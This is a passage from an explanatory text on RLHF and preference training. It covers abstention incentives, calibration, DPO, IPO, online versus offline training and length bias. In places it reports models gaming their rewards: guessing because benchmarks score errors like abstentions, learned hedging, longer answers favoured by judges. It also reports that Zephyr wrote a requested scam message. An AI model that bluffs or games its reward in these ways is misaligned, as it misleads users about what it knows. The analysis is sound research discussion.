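The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than 75%. In general, if a wrong answer loses c points, answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, c is zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

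| Chance of being right | Average score if errors cost 3 points | Average score if errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.6 | 0.1 |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Too harsh a penalty makes the model abstain too often. If an error lost it 99 points, the model should answer only when it was 99% sure, which would make it useless for most questions. Goldberg considered over-abstention an open problem for both kinds of training. He also pointed out that a model which never says "I don't know" gives the trainer no such answer to reward, so it must first be shown some examples of abstaining.

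The RLHF of 2023 relied on comparisons rather than a reward like this, and Schulman thought comparisons gave a poor signal of how much better one answer was than another. In the worked example, a rater may consistently prefer a right answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer, but that gives only the order of the three, while the 75% threshold depends on the sizes of the gaps between them.

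### What the argument assumes

Goldberg wrote that this argument, unlike his other two, "provably holds". The part about demonstrations is strong, because someone who writes answers without knowing what the model knows can't ensure that they train it to recall and never to guess. But this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is necessary. A developer could ask the model each question many times and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for those it usually gets wrong. The developer would need information about the model's own answers, but the training would still be supervised.

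The case for feedback also depends on the model having some signal that separates what it knows from what it is guessing. Without that signal, it can't learn to abstain at the right times. And whoever scores the answers must notice when they are false.

The second condition is demanding. Suppose a rater catches a wrong answer with probability d and otherwise scores it as right. Each error caught lowers the score by four points, from +1 to −3, so the average score for answering becomes

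1 − 4d(1 − p)

If the rater catches every error, answering raises the model's expected reward only when its confidence is above 75%, as before. If the rater catches half, that threshold falls to 50%. If the rater catches only a quarter, it falls to zero, and the penalty no longer discourages guessing.

Raters in 2023 probably missed many factual errors. In Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works* (2023), Lambert described his own experience of labelling comparisons. He read two coherent answers of several paragraphs each and usually chose between them on style. Developers had at most part of the data fact-checked, so raters used gut feeling to judge whether the date of an event was right. Lambert concluded that RLHF did not correct subtle factual errors. He suspected that its reputation for reducing hallucination came from raters catching odd formatting, repeated phrases and other strange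 outputs that people loosely called hallucinations.

According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labellers often lacked the information to check a claim. Long answers are harder to check because they are rarely wrong throughout, and the fault may be one mistake in a hundred lines of code.

### What happened to InstructGPT

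Another reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI had already measured hallucination after each stage of training InstructGPT, and that the reinforcement learning stage had made it worse. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the figures, combined across three model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
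| Made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the hallucination rate by about four fifths, and RLHF then more than doubled it. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues reports a slightly higher rate for InstructGPT, 21%. A commenter defended RLHF by saying the supervised model was better only at the largest size, and only by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with a combined gap of more than nine percentage points.

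A better defence is that this measure covers tasks such as summarising, where the labeller checks whether the answer adds anything that isn't in the supplied text. Goldberg excluded these tasks from his argument and expected supervised training to work well on them. So the result refutes the general claim that RLHF reduces hallucination, but doesn't test his narrower claim about knowledge.

TruthfulQA comes closer to testing that claim, since its questions draw on the model's own knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score slightly and RLHF nearly doubled it, as Schulman's argument would predict. But two of the test's creators pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues that the automatic scoring overstated the gains. When people scored the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small, and one version of the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3. The test also asks about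 popular misconceptions, which a model may have learned thoroughly, rather than facts it never learned.

Rewarding a model for sounding uncertain doesn't teach it when it should be uncertain. When the prompt told InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, it leaned towards uninformative answers over confident falsehoods, and did so better than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it often expressed doubt in the wrong places. It said nobody could accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball straight into a pumpkin at high speed, but when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered the theories of "some experts". Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging.

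### Copying ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the warning about learning from stronger models on a larger scale. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of which came from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

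On standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, however, the imitation models did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. In one example, the researchers asked ChatGPT and an imitation model how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout.

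This is what Schulman and Goldberg would expect, but it doesn't confirm their explanation. The tests counted right answers and did not separate confident errors from admissions of ignorance. The researchers also didn't train the same LLaMA models with feedback to see whether that helped. One result even favours demonstrations. After training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of a factual test, the models improved greatly on that test and approached ChatGPT's accuracy.

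The study by Gudibande and colleagues is stronger evidence about raters. They concluded that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in confident, well-organised answers.

### Whether the model can tell what it knows

Calibration is the main evidence on whether a model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% probability to each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them are right. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and used the probability the model gave each option as its confidence. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but after post-training its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely.

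Feedback training could easily have this effect. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs, while reinforcement learning rewards it for concentrating probability on whatever scores best. The model may then give an answer 90% of the time when that answer has only a 60% chance of being right.

RLHF can distort a model's probabilities without destroying the information in them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities were badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed them on several tests. A temperature of 2.5 divides the logarithm of each probability by 2.5 and rescales the results to add up to one. If training had sharpened a 60–40 split between two answers to 73–27, the adjustment would restore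 it. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that such a simple correction can't undo.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the loss of calibration. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after all its post-training, which included supervised fine-tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured the stages separately on open models and found that instruction tuning significantly harmed calibration, and that longer training harmed it more. Three passes of RLHF after that added no significant harm.

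Another way to measure a model's confidence, besides reading its probabilities, is to ask for it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked chat models to state how likely their answers were to be right. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one as the model's implied confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (zero is perfect), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

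| Model and source of confidence | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
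| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was more accurate in every case. Asking for four possible answers before choosing one usually helped further, but asking the model to reason step by step did not. The improvement was less consistent for Llama 2-Chat, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude was worse on the science questions when it stated its confidence with one guess.

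These results support Schulman's assumption that chat models have some information about whether their answers are correct. They don't show that RLHF produced this information, because Tian and colleagues did not test the same models after supervised fine-tuning alone. The errors on TruthfulQA remained large. A model may assign a high probability to a misconception because it appeared many times in the training data, and the model would then report little uncertainty about it.

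### Feedback from a fact-checker

If the weak point is raters who miss errors, a better-informed judge should help. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one short biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated the job:

1. A Llama model writes ten short biographies of each person, or six answers to each medical question.
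2. GPT-3.5 splits each text into separate claims.
3. A program scores every claim, and the average becomes the text's score.
4. For each pair of texts on the same prompt, the higher-scoring one counts as preferred, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

The researchers scored claims in two ways. In one, a small model checked whether Wikipedia supported the claim. The other used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned the claim into a question, the base model answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. If 14 of 20 answers to "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" were Paris, the claim scored 0.7. This score measures the model's confidence rather than the truth, so it is useful only if the model tends to be more confident in true claims.

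Compared with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, the best versions had error rates 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Training on the Wikipedia scores was the only method tested that gave more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than supervised fine-tuning on both tasks. The version that relied on the model's own confidence came close. The biography training used at most 13,320 pairs, about 1% as many as the human comparisons used to train Llama 2-Chat.

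The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it was trained for these particular tasks and its Wikipedia version was judged by the same kind of score it had learned from. This is still the closest thing to a direct test of Schulman's proposal, and the result supports it. Feedback on a model's own answers made the model more accurate when the judge checked facts. The method did not use PPO, so the improvement came from the feedback rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm.

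When a program picks the better of two whole answers, the preferred answer may still contain false sentences, and training reinforces those too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) scores individual sentences and excludes from training the false ones in the preferred answer and the true ones in the rejected answer. One automatic judge gave it a factuality score of 77.5%, against 56.8% for the 2023 method. A second judge, which checks claims against Wikipedia, gave scores of 25.6% and 22.7%. Both judges found an improvement, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

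Other researchers reward a model's confidence. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used no human labels and ranked a model's answers by how much more probable its chosen tokens were than the alternatives. On arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, this improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

### Tests that reward guessing

Even a developer with a perfect fact-checker may have little reason to penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. This scoring matches the last column of the reward table, where guessing is always the better choice.

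Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 80 of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | Ordinary score | Score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that abstains | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Model that guesses | 680 | 320 | 680 | −280 |

An ordinary leaderboard ranks the guessing model first. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in the test question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a wrong answer loses three points. A model could then adjust its caution to the task, as a student does in an exam with negative marking.

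A year later, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still found that developers generally did not measure calibration, and that instruction tuning and RLHF made it worse even when accuracy rose. The paper attributes part of the worse calibration to the chat format. Instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

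Researchers are still unsure which rewards harm calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with users. The model's calibration error rose by only 0.006, which is less than might be expected and could be chance. Adjusting the probabilities after training cut the error by 40% to 64% in all the models tested, though slightly more error remained in the one trained to agree. This correction makes the reported confidence more accurate, but the model will keep guessing unless its training or instructions penalize a wrong answer more than no answer.

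## The view that the comparisons matter and reinforcement learning does not

The training that made Llama models more factual in 2023 used comparisons but no reinforcement learning. By the middle of that year, some researchers already suspected that most of the benefit of RLHF came from the comparisons. In June, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that until the week before, his answer to why RLHF worked had been "no one knows". He now thought that for RLHF to work, the data had to contain something that ordinary supervised learning could not use, as pairwise preferences did. He also thought RLHF might do well where a model has to change gradually over a difficult course of training, but he considered this less important.

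Refusals illustrate Lambert's point about the data. A developer can take any answer a model gives to a dangerous request, pair it with a stock refusal and mark the refusal as preferred. Fine-tuning on the refusal alone would discard the rejected answer. Lambert called preference data "the most central part of creating models that people love". He described the reinforcement learning stage mostly as a source of difficulty. The reward model has to cover every kind of text the policy might produce, and the training prompts have to cover exactly what the reward model covers. He guessed that this was why so few groups had released RLHF models. He had also heard that DPO was much easier to implement, and thought it could work well for smaller models.

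DPO offered a test of his ranking, since it keeps the comparisons and drops the reinforcement learning.

### How DPO does without a reward model

The best policy under the KL penalty, p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, turns a reward into a policy. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction, to turn a policy into a reward:

1. Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward. This gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z.
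2. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on r(A) − r(B).
3. Subtract. Z is a total over all possible answers to the prompt, so it is the same for A and B, and β log Z cancels.

What remains is

r(A) − r(B) = β log(p(A)/q(A)) − β log(p(B)/q(B))

The loss is the one used to train reward models, −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), with this difference in place of the difference between two scores. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to two answers already in the dataset. The policy serves as its own reward model, with β log(p(y)/q(y)) as the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any preferences a Bradley-Terry reward model can represent correspond to some policy, so the substitution loses no generality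 in principle.

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so for any pair of answers the difference is zero, the modelled chance of preferring the chosen answer is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training with β at 0.1 then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, the difference becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the modelled preference rises to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47. The policy is now about seven times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer, and a twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. With β at 1, the same change would bring the modelled preference to 99%. With a larger β, the policy therefore needs to move less to fit a preference, which keeps it closer to the reference model.

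Each update is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong ordering, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. In the example, that probability is 0.50 at the start and 0.38 after the change. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, making chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely could make the model degenerate.

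The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 6, the loss would again be 0.47, even though the model would be less likely to give the chosen answer than before training. The lost probability would go to answers that nobody had compared.

### DPO's first results against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, they trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot reward against distance from the reference model. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Both methods optimize the same objective, so DPO came closer to the optimum than PPO did.

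On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's output over the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. PPO did much worse when sampling became more random, while DPO's performance changed little. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

People who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when prompted to consider conciseness as well as overall quality, but only 47% of the time when prompted to pick the better summary, which put PPO ahead. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

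PPO may not have been a strong baseline here. People chose the plain supervised model's summaries over PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO training had brought only a modest improvement. Google's researchers got a much larger gain from human feedback on the same kind of summary. For the dialogue test, the DPO researchers tried a public PPO model but found no setting at which it beat its base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute. DPO did about as well as that substitute. The Stanford group, using simulated raters, also found DPO and PPO roughly level.

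The results are clearer evidence that the comparisons matter. Fine-tuning on only the preferred summary in each pair did not significantly improve on the supervised model, much as the Stanford group found. DPO used the same pairs and improved the model considerably, so the contrast with the rejected summary helped in a way that good examples alone did not.

### DPO in working chat models

Five months later a team at Hugging Face showed that DPO could produce a competitive assistant. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started from Mistral 7B, a strong small base model, and used no human labels:

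1. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written, after filtering out faults such as wrong capitals and needless disclaimers.
2. They took 64,000 prompts from a public dataset in which four different models had answered each prompt and GPT-4 had scored the answers.
3. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.
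4. They trained on these pairs with DPO, with β at 0.1.

A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to Davinci003's, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and Llama 2-Chat 70B won 92.7%.

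Zephyr and Llama 2-Chat had different base models and data, so these scores do not show that DPO beats PPO. Xwin-LM, an open 7B model trained with PPO, scored only 6.19 on MT-Bench, but it also did much worse than Zephyr on a test of general knowledge, which suggests that its base model was weaker. Tunstall and colleagues provided better evidence by training Mistral 7B in four ways.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
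|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised, then more of the same on the highest-scoring answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Supervised, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Training on pairs improved the model, while training on the best answers alone again made it worse. The improvement is clear only on MT-Bench, because the 0.4-point rise on AlpacaEval is well within the margin of error. Without supervised fine-tuning, DPO failed. The model could not follow the conversation format and went on to print the markers for new turns.

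Tunstall and colleagues warned that GPT-4, as a judge, tends to favour models trained on its own output, and long answers even when they are wrong. Zephyr was also trained on GPT-4's preferences. It remained far behind the commercial systems in mathematics and coding. It had not been trained for safety, and when asked for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

In November the Allen Institute for AI applied DPO to a model ten times as large, part of the Tülu 2 family introduced in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023). PromptLayer's description of the model, *tulu-2-dpo-70b*, reports scores of 7.89 on MT-Bench and 95.1% on AlpacaEval. Both are higher than Llama 2-Chat 70B's scores, and this time the two models share a base, Llama 2 70B. Their training data still differed, so the gap can't be credited to DPO. But Rafailov and colleagues had left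 open whether DPO would work far beyond 6 billion parameters, and Tülu 2 showed that it did.

### When a preference looks certain

In October 2023, the month Zephyr came out, Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an objection to the theory behind DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked what happens when one of two answers wins every comparison between them.

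In the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward. In DPO, that difference is β times the gap between two log-ratios, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the policy that minimizes it gives the losing answer zero probability. This happens at any value of β, so β no longer keeps the policy near the reference model when preferences are certain.

Few preferences are certain, but a dataset can make them look certain. If 80% of raters would choose A over B, three raters will all choose A 51% of the time. Preference datasets often contain only one judgment of each pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous.

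A separate reward model would also need infinite scores to fit the same data perfectly. In practice, developers limit how closely the reward model fits the data, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. Azar and colleagues argued that this imperfect fit is crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

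Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a target for the gap:

loss = (log(p(chosen)/q(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/q(rejected)) − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target is 5, which is the gap in the worked pair, where one log-probability rose by 2 and the other fell by 3. IPO's loss is zero at that gap, so training on the pair stops, but DPO's loss is still 0.47, and training would widen the gap further.

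If the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability and raters always prefer A, DPO's best policy gives A 100% of the probability whatever the value of β. IPO's gives A 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so the developer can again use β to control how far the policy moves. Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training small policies with three or four possible answers. If an answer had never won a comparison, DPO also drove its probability to zero. That could matter a lot for language models, because most possible answers appear in a dataset once or not at all.

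These experiments involved no language models, and Zephyr's results complicate the prediction. After one pass through the data, Zephyr ordered the training pairs almost perfectly, a clear sign of overfitting. Yet its scores on both chat benchmarks were highest after three passes. Real training runs stop long before reaching the theoretical optimum, and a model can fit its training pairs too closely without its answers getting lower ratings from GPT-4. The objection shows that β alone can't reliably keep a DPO policy near its starting point, but it doesn't show how much harm this does in practice.

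*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from the reference model. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 6, the pair still meets IPO's target of 5.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, later proved a more general result about losses of this type, including DPO and IPO. If the reference model answers some prompts ideally and others badly, then under fairly mild assumptions any such loss that improves the bad answers must also make the ideal ones worse. When the policy equals the reference model, the gap is zero for every pair, and for almost any set of comparisons the loss falls if the policy moves away. This is true both for prompts that need improvement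 and for prompts that don't. The researchers designed new losses to avoid this problem and reported higher win rates than DPO's.

### What a contest between DPO and PPO compares

By spring 2024, researchers were also finding practical disadvantages to training on a fixed dataset. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) lists comparisons from universities, industry and open-source developers in which training on a model's own new answers worked better. Two of the papers it lists appeared in April 2024. Xu and colleagues compared DPO on fixed data with PPO, and argued that DPO faced a harder optimisation problem and depended more on how well the data covered the possible answers. Tajwar and colleagues argued that fixed data are especially limiting when the highest-reward answers are unlike any in the dataset.

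Lambert changed his mind at about the same time. In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, he wrote that the two conditions he had given ten months earlier had swapped places. He now expected exploration through newly generated answers to be far more important than the effects that had given RLHF its reputation as "just style transfer". He quoted Meta's observation about Llama 3 that a model struggling with a reasoning question will sometimes produce the right reasoning but be unable to select it. Meta found that training on preference rankings taught the model to select it. But Meta had used both PPO and DPO, so Llama 3 was not evidence for PPO alone.

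An experiment that compares PPO with ordinary DPO changes three things at once: where the answers come from, whether a separate reward model scores them, and which algorithm updates the weights. Other methods combine these choices differently.

| Method | Trains on the current model's answers | Separate reward model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No | No |
| DPO on new answers that a person or AI judge compares | Yes | No | No |
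| DPO on new answers that a reward model ranks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, repeated in rounds | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPO, as in InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If PPO beats DPO on a fixed dataset, any of the three differences could be the reason. PPO itself does not seem essential, since most of Llama 2-Chat's training rounds used only rejection sampling.

The usual terms obscure some of these differences. *Generalized Preference Optimization* calls training "offline" when the dataset does not come from interactive collection with the model being trained, as in ordinary DPO. "Online" training keeps generating answers and getting judgments of them. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat whose answers the model learns from as a separate question. They call only the current model's answers "on-policy" and all others "off-policy",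 including those from an earlier version of the same model. If a developer samples a set of pairs from the supervised model and then trains it on them with DPO, the training is offline, but the data are on-policy at the first step and become less so with every update.

### Changing the answers but not the algorithm

Swamy and colleagues took PPO out of the comparison by using DPO's loss for both kinds of training. They worked with the Pythia family of open models and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. Offline training was ordinary DPO. The online version worked as follows:

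1. A reward model starts from the same supervised model as the policy and trains on the same human comparisons.
2. The policy writes 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranks them.
3. The top and bottom summaries become a new pair, and the policy trains on these pairs with DPO.

The settings and the number of training steps were identical, and GPT-4o judged the results. Online training won, and its lead in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers varied the amount of human data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without further human judgments. A weak baseline probably doesn't explain the lead, because the researchers had spent a long time tuning offline DPO and got much higher scores from it than earlier papers had.

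The lead can't come from PPO, because nobody used it. It could come from the new answers, the separate reward model or both, since the online version added both at once. One of the paper's side experiments suggests that both help. Using a DPO model's implicit reward to pick the best of several answers from the same model raised the win rate somewhat, and a separate reward model picked significantly better answers.

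This result is odd in theory because the new summaries contain no new human judgments. The reward model learned about preferences only from the comparisons that DPO used, and passing information through another model can lose information but not add any. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They then tested several explanations for why the results differ in practice.

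| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra samples make the search for a good policy easier | Nearly triple the training data for online DPO with new prompts | Win rate barely rose |
| DPO on fixed data does not hold the policy close enough to the reference model | Use the same form of penalty for both | Online training still led |
| Reward models gain more than policies from varied data | Use only answers from the supervised model | An online round still improved the DPO model |
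| Reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | Compare separate and implicit reward models on familiar and unfamiliar answers | Separate models did better on both |

The last result agrees with Tajwar and colleagues. However, the separate reward model was more accurate than the DPO model even on ordinary held-out pairs, although both began as the same network and were trained on the same comparisons. That difference might explain why the separate model also rated unfamiliar answers better, but it doesn't explain why that model learned more from the same data. The researchers did not rule out the other explanations, and concluded only that none of them accounted for the whole gap.

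### Why checking can be easier to learn than writing

They favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, which means that checking a solution is simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a person checking a route only has to see that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a person walking the maze has to know the right turn at every junction. A few comparisons between good and bad routes could teach the rule for checking, but they would not show which way to turn at many of the junctions.

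In RLHF, a separate reward model gives each complete answer one score, and the policy is trained to write answers. DPO removes the separate reward model. Its implicit reward is a sum over tokens of how much more probable each has become, so learning it means learning which token to prefer at every point in the answer. This is the same task as learning to write, which is harder than scoring a complete answer, so removing the reward model does not remove the harder problem.

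Many policies fit a limited set of comparisons equally well but behave very differently on new prompts, and DPO on fixed data can end up with any of them. Two-stage training first fits a reward model to the comparisons, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions when simple ones fit. The second stage then looks for a policy that does well by that reward model, which excludes every policy that only a complicated reward would favour. Two-stage training adds no information about preferences. Its advantage comes from assuming that what people want is fairly simple, and it helps to the extent that this is true.

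Checking a summary appears to take less capacity than writing one. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes for best-of-N sampling, one much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better.

Their explanation also makes a risky prediction. Where checking is as hard as writing, online training should lose its advantage. They tried two such tasks:

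- The model had to summarise each post in two words. With so little to write, choosing a good summary and recognising one are nearly the same problem. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. A round of online training raised the offline model's win rate by about 1 point at most.
- A formula called ROUGE-L replaced human preferences. It measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human-written summary. To check an answer by this standard, a model would need to know the human summary of every post, and if it knew that it could simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement. Another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

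Online training improved on DPO in every other experiment in the paper. The generation-verification gap is the best-supported explanation of this advantage so far, because it predicted where the advantage would disappear. Few explanations of why RLHF works have made that kind of prediction.

Both tests can be explained in other ways. Two-word summaries may leave too little room for any method to improve. The reward model in the ROUGE-L test had to predict a match with texts it had never seen, so it may have been inaccurate. An inaccurate reward model would make online training useless under almost any theory. All the experiments also concern summarisation with one family of models. Finally, the explanation implies that the online advantage should vanish with enough human comparisons, since a model could eventually learn from them how to write as well as how to judge, but the lead showed no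 sign of shrinking with the data available.

A network may need fewer comparisons to learn to judge answers than to learn to write them. This argument resembles Meta's claim that people can judge answers better than they can write them.

### Online and offline training by 2026

Research since 2024 has mostly supported a narrower form of the view that comparisons matter and reinforcement learning does not. PPO is optional, and comparisons provide something that good examples alone don't, as training only on the winning answers showed in Rafailov's, Tunstall's and the Stanford experiments. But training on fresh answers usually works better than training on fixed ones. Generating answers, scoring them and learning from the scores is reinforcement learning in Goldberg's broad sense, even when the update uses DPO's loss.

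Offline training is still used. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the evidence that online methods often do better but maintain that offline methods are still worth developing. One reason is that a small group can reuse a public dataset and train in hours, without generating text or running a reward model alongside the policy. A developer can also start with offline DPO and then add a round of online training, as Swamy and colleagues did with good results.

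Zhao and colleagues point out that offline data, meaning answers from elsewhere, can also show a model behaviour it would rarely produce by itself, while training on the model's own answers can correct the mistakes it really makes. In their April 2026 survey, they conclude that progress depends increasingly on how developers combine such training stages rather than on finding a single best objective.

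The strongest support for online training comes from reasoning models such as o1 and R1, which, as Swamy and colleagues note, learned from their own attempts. The generation-verification gap is especially wide on reasoning tasks, because a short program can check an answer that takes pages to derive, and no model has to learn how to check it. The same reasoning led Swamy and colleagues to expect a larger online advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as multi-turn conversations or work by AI agents. They had not tested this, and their experiments covered only summaries of Reddit posts.

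## The view that much of the gain is length and style

Most of the evidence that training on comparisons helps comes from win rates, and the judges often prefer long answers. The Stanford group's raters preferred them, as did GPT-4 when it compared summaries. If raters reward length, a reward model learns to reward it too, and training then makes answers longer whether or not they get better. On this view, much of RLHF's apparent success in 2023 came from changes in length, layout and tone.

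Researchers had known since 2020 that RLHF made answers longer, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement the added length could explain.

### Comparing answers of the same length

In "A Long Way to Go" (2023), Singhal et al. trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three public sets of comparisons. WebGPT has 19,600 human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies from a model prompted to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other.

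PPO raised both reward and length on all three. To separate the gain in reward from the effect of length, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. They averaged these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

Suppose answers are either short or long. Before PPO, 80 of 100 answers are short, with an average reward of 0, and 20 are long, with an average of 1. After PPO, 20 are short, with an average of 0.1, and 80 are long, with an average of 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. But answers of the same length improve by only 0.1, so the non-length share of the gain is 14%. The rest comes from writing long answers more often.

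| Comparisons | Average length before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 tokens | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 tokens | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 tokens | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

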